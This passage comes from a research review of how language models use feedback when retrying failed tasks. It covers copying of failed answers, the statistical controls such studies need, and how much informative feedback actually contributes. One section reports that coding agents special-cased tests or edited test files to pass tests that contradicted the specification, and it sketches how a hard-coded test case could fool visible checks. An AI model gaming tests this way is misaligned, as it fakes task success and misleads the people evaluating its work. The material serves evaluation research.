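The follow-up used Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello, with eight models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. When Gumaan created the failed moves by altering a correct move or picking one at random, the gain averaged −1.38 nats per token, and copying again accounted for almost all of it. Only four models had a clearly negative gain, and Llama-3.2-1B had a positive one. When the failed moves were mistakes that ranked among a model's own top three moves, the gain averaged +1.34. Greedy decoding would produce 66% of these mistakes before the failure and 32% after it.

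Once a move was in the context, its probability depended much less on how likely it had been before. Moves that started below 1% became more likely, while those that started above 30% became less likely. A description of the failure that omitted the move preserved most of the model's earlier preferences, so writing out the move had an effect beyond the weakening that any change to the prompt might cause.

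Verma's models often rewrote their own failed programs almost unchanged, which seems to contradict the result for likely moves. Answer length may explain the difference. A move takes only a few tokens and can have a probability of 30%. If every token in a 100-token program has a probability of 95%, the whole program has a probability of only 0.6%. Even a program the model just wrote was unlikely beforehand, so a copy in the context can make it much more likely. This is a conjecture, because the follow-up didn't include programs.

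Greedy decoding still made clean retries repetitive in the games. When two of the models played freely, 94% of their failed moves were exact repeats if the failures were deleted from the context, compared with 72% if they were kept.

### Contamination or unequal difficulty

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, studies the same problem through success rates, with a model of what he calls context contamination. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$. Every attempt after a failure has a lower probability, $p_1$, because the failed attempt is in the context. The probability of success within $K$ attempts is then

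$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang fitted this formula to results for Verdent, a commercial coding agent. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent solved 76.1% of 500 software issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6% of the issues. Yang's formula matches both observed figures with $p_0=0.761$ and $p_1=0.113$. Assuming eight tool calls per attempt, Yang concludes that each call is about seven times as likely to fail after a failed attempt.

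The close fit is weak evidence for contamination, because Yang chose two parameters to match two numbers. The 98.6% prediction also assumes that all the issues are equally hard. If the agent instead had a 98% chance on three quarters of the issues and a 9.6% chance on the rest, it would solve 75.9% on the first attempt and 81.5% within three, even with independent retries and no contamination.

Measuring the overall success rate over more attempts wouldn't separate the two explanations. Suppose that a share $h$ of the tasks has success probability $p_1$ on every attempt, and the agent always solves the others. After $K$ independent attempts, the unsolved share is $h(1-p_1)^K$. Setting

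$$h=\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$$

makes this equal to $(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$, which is exactly the unsolved share in Yang's formula. With the values for Verdent, $h$ is about 27%. The two explanations predict the same curve for any number of attempts.

Yang doesn't test whether unequal task difficulty explains Verdent's shortfall. He does attribute larger shortfalls to it in two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, which started each retry afresh. If their attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard, their success rates within five attempts would have been 86.7% and 79.0%, but the actual rates were 49.5% and 44.1%. Yang acknowledges that his model leaves out task difficulty.

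It isn't clear whether Verdent's failed attempts stayed in context. Verdent describes only "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which it says were motivated by the trials and rollbacks of ordinary programming. The agent's second and third attempts recovered 21% of its first-attempt failures. In the GPT-5 runs that Huang analysed, two blind retries recovered 22%. The comparison is loose because the agents differ, but it shows that retries can perform this poorly without contamination from a failed attempt.

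Yang also proves that clearing the context always helps, but only by assuming that $p_1$ is lower than $p_0$. Testing that assumption requires retrying the same failed tasks with and without the failed attempt in the context, as in the experiments by Verma and by Li and Li.

### Editing the mistake out of the answer

Instead of deleting the whole attempt, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, corrected the mistake inside the model's previous answer, cut the text that depended on it, and let the model continue from there. They compared this with ordinary feedback in a new message.

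GPT-5-mini replaced the human expert. Given the correct answer, it identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. In a third arm, the model received the edited answer in a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in context. The table shows the share of problems solved by the end of nine rounds of feedback on MATH-hard (difficult maths problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

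| Model and benchmark | First answer | Feedback in a new message | Edited answer, history kept | Edited answer, history removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-hard | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH-hard | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GPQA | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

The last arm beat the one that kept the history by 1.6 to 8.0 points. This fits the idea that the old answer pulls the model back, but the model also continued the edited answer in the last arm, while in the other it was asked for a new response. The gains from the edit itself are harder to interpret because the edit put a corrected step into the model's reasoning. Editing still beat ordinary feedback when the feedback identified the error without giving the correction.

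Choi and colleagues tested the effect of the conversation history more directly, using logic-grid puzzles. They regenerated responses with only the problem, the latest answer and the latest feedback in context. The full history helped models keep entries that were already right. In longer conversations, however, it also made Gemma and Llama less likely to fix wrong entries that the feedback hadn't mentioned. Copying could produce both effects, since it preserves correct and incorrect entries alike.

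### Restarting a coding agent

A coding agent's failed attempt leaves a conversation and edited files, and an experimenter can clear either one. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, cleared only the conversation. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 0.7 on four hard issues from SymPy, a mathematics library. After three invalid tool responses in a row, the agent began a new conversation containing the original issue and a summary of its file changes.

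The agent succeeded in none of 20 attempts with this reset available and one of 20 without it. The reset stopped invalid responses from ending the run, but the agent then used up its remaining calls, and the average cost rose by 57%. The old conversation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain these failures. The experiment can't show much more, because the agent almost never solved the issues with or without the reset, and any faulty edits stayed in the files.

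In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cleared the conversation and restored the files, but in one arm they offered the old edits as a patch that the agent could inspect, apply or ignore. The prompt described the patch as unverified. A small monitoring model determined when to stop a run and restart.

Without restarts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the issues. With a monitor set to interrupt about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the model solved 66.8% after a fresh restart and 71.8% with the optional patch. The patch arm also did better with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-31B, by 2.2 and 1.6 points at the same setting.

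These figures overstate what the patch would add to a loop that retries only verified failures. About three of the five extra points for Qwen3.6-27B came from runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not intervened. Among the runs that were actually failing, the agent recovered 28.9% with the patch and 20.2% without it. The difference is still substantial, although the runs with the patch also used more tokens. Failed work can evidently help a retry when the model is free to ignore it.

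### How far this extends to larger models

Within each model family Gumaan tested on tool calls, the larger models had a weaker tendency to repeat the failed call. A line fitted to all six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan reports the estimate mainly to warn against relying on it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models. They gave 11 reasoning models hard problems with and without a wrong draft solution in the context. When there was a draft, they told the model to check it before writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy on selected problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, with 16 samples per problem for the open models.

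| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, wrong draft | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The wrong draft greatly lowered the accuracy of some open models far larger than Gumaan's. The two closed models lost much less, and GPT-5's accuracy changed by only about a point on the 2024 versions of these competitions. Factors other than size also matter, since a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost 9 points on the HMMT problems while GPT-OSS-20B lost 38. Training may be one of them. In the games study, a base model from the OLMo 2 family had a negative gain, most of which disappeared when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers.

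On most benchmarks, telling the open models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. For Game of 24, Cheng and colleagues represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without it, even when the prompt labelled the draft as wrong.

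Three of the open models wrote the drafts, so most models were given another model's mistake. GPT-5 may be less likely to reject its own mistakes than a weaker model's, and in a retry loop it would be given its own.

Outside users of most closed models can't get the token probabilities needed to compute corrective gain. For those models, evaluators have to measure the failed attempt's pull from the model's behaviour, for instance by counting how often a retry resubmits the failed answer unchanged.

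## Testing whether informative feedback helps larger models

In the placebo experiments on small models, showing the failed attempt often lowered performance as much as the feedback raised it. Larger models benefit more from an informative message, but how much of the improvement can be attributed to the message depends on the control. A comparison isolates the effect of the feedback's content if both arms show the model the same failed attempt, allow the same number of tries and differ only in the information in the message. Few studies of larger models meet all three conditions.

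### A score for attempts with feedback

In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues define a counterpart to pass@k for retries with feedback. Let $V_i(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ passes task $i$ and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ tasks,

$$\text{Seq@}K=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E\left[\max_{1\le t\le K}V_i(Y_{i,t})\right],\qquad Y_{i,t}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,H_{i,t-1}).$$

The history $H_{i,t-1}$ contains all earlier attempts at the task and their feedback. The maximum is 1 if any attempt passes. Without the history, the formula gives pass@k, so both scores allow the same number of attempts and count success the same way. The gap between them is the net effect of everything in the history.

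A Seq@K score means little unless the evaluator also states the kind of feedback. Yen and colleagues used three modes:

- **Binary feedback** is a bare verdict. On coding tasks, the message states that the solution failed the hidden tests and asks for a revision.
- **Raw verifier feedback** passes on what the checker found, such as up to two failed tests with the expected and actual outputs, or a verdict on each item of a grading rubric.
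- **Critic feedback** is a critique by a language model, which may be the model under test or another one, and which may or may not have seen the rubric.

All three modes keep the earlier attempts in the context by default, so comparing the modes with each other comes much closer to isolating the effect of the message than comparing a mode with pass@k.

Across 26 non-coding pairs of a model and a benchmark, pass@5 and Seq@5 had a rank correlation of 0.68. Much of this agreement arises because both scores include the first attempt. The gains from attempts two to five had a correlation of −0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. In 11 pairs, four extra independent samples added nothing, while feedback added between 6.7 and 70 points. With so many gains from independent sampling tied at zero, the correlation provides little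 information about how the two kinds of gain are related.

### When a bare verdict is enough

The most interesting case of apparent self-diagnosis is in the coding results. Four models wrote programs for MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, where each task requires solving a base problem and then a harder one that builds on it. Each score is the average of three runs at temperature 0.7, with up to five attempts per task.

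| Benchmark and model | Independent samples | Verdict only | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 80.7% | 98.5% |
| MBPP Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6% | 62.2% | 97.8% |
| MBPP Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3% | 58.5% | 77.0% |
| MBPP Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2% | 48.1% | 67.4% |
| HumanEval Pro, Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| HumanEval Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
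| HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

With a bare verdict, Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 points above independent sampling on one benchmark and 26 on the other. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10 points, and the other two models gained almost nothing.

Extra attempts can't explain Sonnet's gain, because the control also had five. Outside diagnostic information can't explain it either, because the message contained none. Any information about the fault had to come from Sonnet's own program and the fact that it had failed. This result is some of the stronger evidence for self-diagnosis, and Yen and colleagues interpret it that way.

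A less impressive explanation, though, is that a model that sees its failures can try something different each time without identifying what was wrong. Independent samples can make the same mistake five times.

Elimination would work especially well if the task description were incomplete. Yen and colleagues dropped 15 of the original 100 coding tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they note that other defects may remain. Sonnet solved 35.8% of the HumanEval Pro tasks in five independent tries, but 97.5% when given the failed tests. This wide gap suggests that some prompts still left out a detail the tests required. If so, Sonnet may have passed by trying another plausible reading of the task. That is a sensible way to use a failing verdict, but it doesn't involve finding an error in its reasoning.

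Two more arms would help settle this. One would show the earlier programs with a neutral message, to separate the effect of the verdict from that of seeing the old answers. The other would draw fresh samples without any history and discard those that behave like an earlier failure. If discarding repeats closed the gap, ruling out failed answers would be enough to explain it. The prompts also differed slightly, since the model was told it could revise after a failure only in the sequential arm.

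Copying accounts for part of the difference between models. In the coding runs, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek and none for Sonnet or Gemini. Resubmitting a failed program unchanged can't make it pass, so copying may have cancelled out any benefit Qwen got from the verdict, but it can't explain DeepSeek's result.

The last two columns of the table give a cleaner test of the feedback's content, because both conditions include the earlier programs. Adding the failed tests raised the score in all eight rows, by 13 to 56 points. However, those failed tests came from the same tests that decided the score, so some of the gain may come from showing the model part of what the verifier checks.

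### Telling the model what the grader wants

A verdict was much less useful on tasks with a long grading rubric. Yen and colleagues gave five models 30 tasks each from CLBench DKR, a benchmark of reasoning with specialist knowledge. One task is to review a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. They took the criteria that a model's first attempt failed and measured the share that its best later attempt satisfied.

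| What the model saw on later attempts | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Only the task (independent samples) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% |
| Feedback from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Feedback from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

The critic without the rubric is a strict control because its message looks like expert feedback and is a capable model's attempt to help. Retries with its feedback still did no better than independent sampling. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6 Max, both critics gave their feedback as questions, and access to the rubric still raised the repair rate by 28 to 42 points. For Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the critic with the rubric gave direct instructions while the one without it asked questions, so style may have contributed to their gains.

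The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, but the useful part was what the grader would look for rather than an error in the model's reasoning. A critic who has read the rubric may also disclose part of the answer. The comparison suggests that self-diagnosis is feasible only when the model knows the requirements, as in programming, where code can often be checked against the task description.

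*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale. It has 1,000 problems in 11 subject areas, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it satisfied every item. Each model revised its answers up to four times, either without guidance or with feedback on the items it had failed.

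| Model | First answer | Revised without guidance | Revised with failed items identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The main comparison has no independent-sampling arm, and models without guidance could stop revising at any point. The last two columns therefore overstate how much the content of the feedback contributed. A smaller experiment by Lee and colleagues handles these problems better by giving models feedback on only half of the checklist. The models largely fixed the items they were told about and struggled with the rest. Both halves went through the same retries, so any benefit from extra draws or computation should have applied to both.

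In another condition, the models got the evaluation criteria without any advice on how to meet them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reached 75.8% instead of 31.3%, so most of its difficulty was knowing what to fix. The experiment lacks an obvious control, which is to put the same criteria in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues clarified the requirements in the first prompt of a writing task, first attempts beat the revised answers.

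Even a revision that follows all the feedback can fail by breaking something else. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label 842 revisions from instruction-following, specialist-knowledge and coding tasks. It labeled 44% as addressing all the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. On the podcast task, GPT-5.2 went from four failed requirements to one over five attempts but never passed. Its last revision fixed the remaining failure but broke a requirement it had previously met.

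### When another model writes the feedback

A critic doesn't need privileged information to be useful if it finds mistakes better than the model does. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał and colleagues tested this with thirteen open-weight models of 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model attempted the tasks as a student and, as a teacher, commented on failed attempts without being given the solution. That made 169 student-teacher pairs for each of four benchmarks: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (Linguini) and grid puzzles (ARC-AGI1).

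The table shows average accuracy within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in parentheses. In self-refinement, the student gets only a request to correct its previous solution. In self-feedback, the student model also generates the feedback.

| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 43.9% (+20.7) | 52.8% (+17.8) | 12.0% (+7.6) | 18.2% (+11.6) |
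| Self-feedback | 48.6% (+24.7) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 26.9% (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5% (+36.9) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

Self-refinement alone achieves more than half of the best-teacher gain on Omni-MATH. The best teacher still added a good deal, but how much it added over blind resampling is unknown. The self-refinement arm keeps the student's previous answer in the context, and anchoring on that answer may have made it a weaker baseline than starting afresh. Cupiał and colleagues also picked the best teacher for each student using the reported tasks, which favours teachers that scored well by chance.

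The mathematics and language results are the easiest to interpret. On Codeforces the teacher also saw test results, and on ARC-AGI1 it saw a report on what was wrong with the submitted grid. This was true even when the model was its own teacher, so on those two benchmarks self-feedback included outside information that the self-refinement arm lacked. A further problem on ARC-AGI1 is that Gemma4-31B solved 53.3% of the tasks on its first attempt in the self-feedback arm but only 10.5% in the self-refinement arm, before any feedback. That one student accounts for roughly four of the 8.7 points between the two arms' averages.

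The results also varied widely between students, which the averages don't show. With self-feedback on Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 34.4% to 62.9%, but GPT-OSS-120B fell from 67.8% to 61.5%. Qwen3.5-9B's gain may be because a separate critique helps some models find their mistakes. It may also be due to extra computation, because the model could write up to 8,192 tokens as the teacher and another 8,192 as the student.

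Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the student matters more than the teacher. Depending on the benchmark, the student's identity explained 80% to 96% of the variation in gains between student-teacher pairs, while the teacher's explained 1% to 13%. But these gains include whatever a student would have achieved by trying again on its own, so they don't show that students differ that much in how well they use feedback. On Omni-MATH, self-refinement alone gained 7.4 points for Llama-1B and 49.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. Subtracting each student's self-refinement gain first would make the comparison fairer.

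The overall percentages are misleading for choosing a teacher. With the student fixed, the gap between the best and worst teacher averaged 9 to 16 points. The best teacher wasn't always the strongest solver, and in roughly 30% to 41% of comparisons, the weaker solver was the better teacher.

### Holding the location of the mistake fixed

Feedback often conveys both where an error is and what is wrong with it. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning Jury*. They had the model nemotron-3-super write 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME math competition. A panel of four other models then looked for faulty steps and flagged 877 of the 1,920 solutions.

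Nemotron retried every flagged problem in two arms. In both, it received its previous solution, the numbers of the suspicious steps and an instruction to solve the problem again from scratch. Only one arm included the panel's explanation of each fault and its severity.

| Feedback | Correct after retry | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step numbers only | 624 of 877 (71.2%) | 146 of 372 (39.2%) | 27 of 505 (5.3%) |
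| Step numbers, explanation and severity | 668 of 877 (76.2%) | 181 of 372 (48.7%) | 18 of 505 (3.6%) |

The explanations fixed more wrong answers and broke fewer right ones. Because solutions to the same problem aren't independent, Wang and colleagues also averaged the difference within each problem, which gave an advantage of 4.1 points (95% interval 2.3 to 6.1).

This is one of the best-controlled results on how feedback content affects a capable model, because the old solution, the flagged locations and the number of retries were the same. The difference could still come from the explanation of the error, the severity label or a correction, since some explanations included the right value.

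The experiment can't show how much either kind of feedback adds to a blind retry, because it had no blind-retry arm. But one could estimate the blind recovery rate from the 64 solutions to each problem and use it as a baseline for the 39.2% and 48.7%.

*RePoT* (Mazaheri, 2026) included a blind control arm but tested a different kind of information. The model writes a program that prints a list of moves for a puzzle such as the Tower of Hanoi. If the plan fails, a simulator finds the first illegal move and gives the model a checkpoint containing the last valid state, the most recent valid moves, the legal moves from that state, and the error. The model then continues from there. In the control arm, it writes a new plan from the beginning. Both arms use one extra call.

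The checkpoint did clearly better with Gemini 3.5 Flash (87.7% against 84.1%) and Gemma 4 26B (69.2% against 54.2%). It did clearly worse with GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning (61.4% against 68.0%) and Nemotron-3 Nano (10.8% against 34.2%). The other four comparisons showed no clear difference. All the runs nominally used temperature 0, which may have weakened the blind control.

Mazaheri suggests that checkpoints help when the first plan gets far before failing, which happens more often with capable models. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, models recovered far more often with a checkpoint than with an error message alone. The size of that advantage is unclear because the paper's abstract puts recovery from error messages below 3.1%, while its introduction gives 20.7%. With a checkpoint, the simulator has already established which moves were sound and where they led, so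 a success shows that the model can finish from a correct position but doesn't show that it found its own error.

### Why correct feedback can still fail

A model that still fails after good feedback may have been unable to use it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The models included Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

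Informative feedback worked much better than a bare verdict. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points higher than with the verdict, though that gap is only eight problems out of 30. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points higher. Both arms kept all earlier answers in context and allowed the same number of tries, so the content of the feedback probably caused the difference. But the feedback writer knew the solution, so the models may have been following a worked answer more than correcting their reasoning.

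All the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On AIME, even the best were 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify Claude's remaining errors. It attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the task, to Claude not following clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options. MMLU questions have four options, so a program that never repeated a rejected option would answer every question correctly within four attempts.

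To reduce this repetition, the researchers drew 25 answers at each step and chose one that the model hadn't already tried. Accuracy rose but stayed below the target. Anchoring on old answers therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used tasks that a program can check completely, so the quality of the feedback was not in doubt. One task was to write a text that had an exact number of words and included certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or cut. The models could revise up to eight times.

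With this kind of feedback, average success over three types of task ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. The main experiment had no arm without feedback, so these scores don't show how much the feedback contributed.

Two side experiments are more useful as designs. In the first, different models revised the same drafts, so any gap between them comes from how they revise, not from the quality of their own first drafts. When revising drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B met the word-count requirements in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%.

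In the second, the draft stayed the same, and only the target length and the matching numbers in the feedback changed. If a model uses the content of the message, its edits should follow those numbers. Gemma 2 9B's typical edits followed them fairly closely, but Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero words for every request, from cutting 10 words to adding 20. This test isolates the effect of content better than most placebos do, because the length and layout of the message barely change. With `second_largest`, an evaluator could keep the failed program, change only the failing input in the report, and check whether the repair addresses that input.

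Using the content of one message wasn't enough to finish the task, though. Gemma 2 9B's edits were well directed, but it met the word-count requirements in only 29.6% of cases. Failed runs also tended to repeat themselves, and 85% of those on the word-count tasks returned to an exact earlier draft. Deleting the earlier conversation once a run started repeating, while keeping the current draft and feedback, made two models 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to stop repeating on the next step. Their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

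### Agents that fail partway through a task

An agent's failed run can contain dozens of actions, so feedback on the outcome may not show what went wrong. *AgentTether* (2026) compares several ways of retrying 123 failed agent runs. Blind retries repaired 43.1% of them, and retries with outcome feedback repaired 39.0%. Retries with a diagnosis that traced the failure to an earlier decision repaired 60.2%, or 21 more runs than blind retries. Adding guidance during the new run raised this to 69.1%. The improvement over outcome feedback suggests that the content of the diagnosis mattered, though the diagnosis also took extra computation.

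Comparing different kinds of failure gives weaker evidence than comparing different ways of retrying the same failures. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026), changing the agent's setup rescued 23.4% of the failures that had produced a visible error the agent could act on and correct locally, and 9.5% of those with no visible error on record. The visible errors may have helped the agent, but failures that produce clear errors may also be easier to fix. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to rerun both groups without the change, or hide the error messages in half of the first group.

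Restoring an agent to the moment before a mistake allows a tighter control. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a proposed repair replaces the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ with another action $a'_t$, and the agent continues from there. The control repeats the original action from the same restored state and also lets the agent continue. The effect of the repair is

$$\rho=P(\text{success}\mid a'_t)-P(\text{success}\mid a_t),$$

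with five continuations to estimate each probability. Both arms start from exactly the same point and include the same amount of fresh sampling.

The control is important because continuing from the original mistake can work surprisingly well. *MASIF* (2026) applies a similar test to seven setups in which several models work together, with corrections written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of them, correcting the faulty step rescued substantially more failures than replaying it. In another, which solved maths problems, replaying the faulty step unchanged rescued 42.1% of failures, and correcting it had no clear additional benefit.

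## Ruling out that the feedback gave the answer away

Many of the largest gains from informative feedback came when the message revealed part of what the verifier checks. A model can then succeed by copying a value or eliminating an option, without finding the mistake in its first attempt. On a multiple-choice test, even telling the model only that its answer was wrong reveals a lot, because it rules out one of a few options.

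### Crossing off an option

Someone guessing among four options has a 1/4 chance of being right. If the first guess is wrong and they don't repeat it, the chance rises to 1/3, and after another wrong guess to 1/2. They therefore have a 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 chance of recovering from a wrong first guess within two retries. Being told "wrong" reveals the answer to a true-or-false question, but rules out only one of countless values when the answer is a free-form number.

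In the ContraPrompt paper, Rishav and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 24% of its first-attempt failures on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, when it retried. It had up to three attempts per question, and after a wrong answer it received the message "Your previous answer was incorrect. Think more carefully." Guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would correct 33% of failures on the first retry and 67% within two. The reported rate is below both, so it can't by itself show better reasoning. The rate may also rest on only four or five corrected questions, if Haiku got about 63% of the 50 training questions right, as it did on the test set.

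The one-in-three baseline assumes that the model can see which option it chose. If the loop added only the feedback message to the prompt, a guesser wouldn't know which option to avoid, and its chance of answering correctly would stay at 25%, almost exactly the reported rate.

A rate below chance doesn't show that the model was guessing, either, because models don't spread their errors evenly. Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 60%, another 30%, and the right answer and the last option 5% each. With that first option ruled out, it would choose the right answer only 12.5% of the time, so a recovery rate of 24% would be an improvement. If the right answer is usually the model's second choice, ruling out the first can produce a rate far above the one in three expected by chance, without any new reasoning.

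A better baseline uses the model's own probabilities, which an evaluator can estimate by sampling each question many times. If the correct option has probability $p_c$ and each wrong option $j$ has probability $p_j$, elimination alone recovers this share of the failures on a question:

$$R_{\text{elim}}=\frac{1}{1-p_c}\sum_{j\ne c}p_j\,\frac{p_c}{1-p_j}.$$

If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and three wrong answers 50%, 10% and 10% of the time, resampling without feedback corrects 30% of its failures. Excluding the answer that just failed and resampling from the rest raises this to 52%.

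An evaluator can also test elimination directly by deleting the rejected option and asking the question again in a fresh context, with no mention of an earlier attempt. If the model does as well this way as it does with feedback, elimination is enough to explain the recoveries.

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, ran a similar control, although theirs also told the model that it was wrong. Llama 3 8B answered 66.9% of a set of four-option biology questions correctly. After one retry, accuracy was 83.0% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong, and 83.1% when it was also barred from choosing the same option. The restriction made almost no difference because the model changed nearly every rejected answer without it.

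Llama recovered about 49% of its failures, well above the guessing rate of 33%, but that could simply mean its second choice was often right. Pan and Wang also tested versions of the model trained to suppress this knowledge. With two of the three training methods, first-attempt accuracy fell to about 25%, yet the models recovered 60% to 68% of their failures when they couldn't choose the rejected option again. A high recovery rate can therefore reflect knowledge that the first answer didn't reveal.

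### Expected outputs and hidden tests

In code, the giveaway is usually the expected output. The message about `second_largest` shows that `[5, 5, 3]` should return 3. On the retry, the model could keep the faulty program and add one line, `if xs == [5, 5, 3]: return 3`. The new program would pass that test but still return 7 for `[7, 7, 2]`, where the right answer is 2.

Hidden tests expose this kind of special-casing. A test is hidden only if it appears in neither the prompt nor the feedback, and its result doesn't affect whether the loop retries or which attempt it submits.

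In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding agents take shortcuts to pass tests they can see. They altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written specification, then told the models to follow the specification. A program that follows the specification can't pass these tests, so every pass comes from a shortcut. When they made one expected output wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software issues, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench. On the software issues, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests, while Claude models mostly edited the test files.

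When agents could submit several times and see which tests failed, their average pass rate on unaltered software issues rose from 80% to 83%. On issues with contradictory tests, where passing meant cheating, it rose from 33% to 38%. The number of submissions changed along with the feedback, so these comparisons don't isolate the feedback's effect. The agents could also open the test files, which gave them more opportunity to cheat than a short error report would.

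Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered honest performance. Instructions also made a large difference. On one set of altered LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. The coding feedback in *Seq@K* ends with an instruction not to hard-code the cases shown. That instruction may well discourage copying, but an evaluator needs hidden tests to check whether it did.

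In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) scored retries on hidden tests. Five models wrote programs for security-sensitive tasks, and each program had to work correctly and resist attacks. When a program failed a visible test, the model saw the failure and could revise the program up to twice.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
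|---|---|---|
| Passed all visible tests, out of 465 | 213 | 360 |
| Of these, failed a hidden test | 12 (5.6%) | 50 (13.9%) |

After feedback, 147 programs that had failed the visible tests passed them. Of these, 38 (26%) failed a hidden test, and at least 29 others had already passed all the hidden tests before any feedback. The number of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by only 80, so the visible tests made the gain look almost twice as large as it was.

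Task difficulty, rather than copying, could explain some of the 38 hidden failures. Programs that need a retry tend to come from harder tasks, where a repair is more likely to be incomplete even if it copies nothing from the feedback. Sampling new programs without feedback would show how often those that pass the visible tests still fail the hidden ones.

Splitting the tests at random into visible and hidden sets can put near-duplicates in both, so that a narrow fix for a visible test also passes a hidden one. Liang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the tests by type of behaviour or attack. They also searched every prompt and feedback message for names, descriptions and text from the hidden tests.

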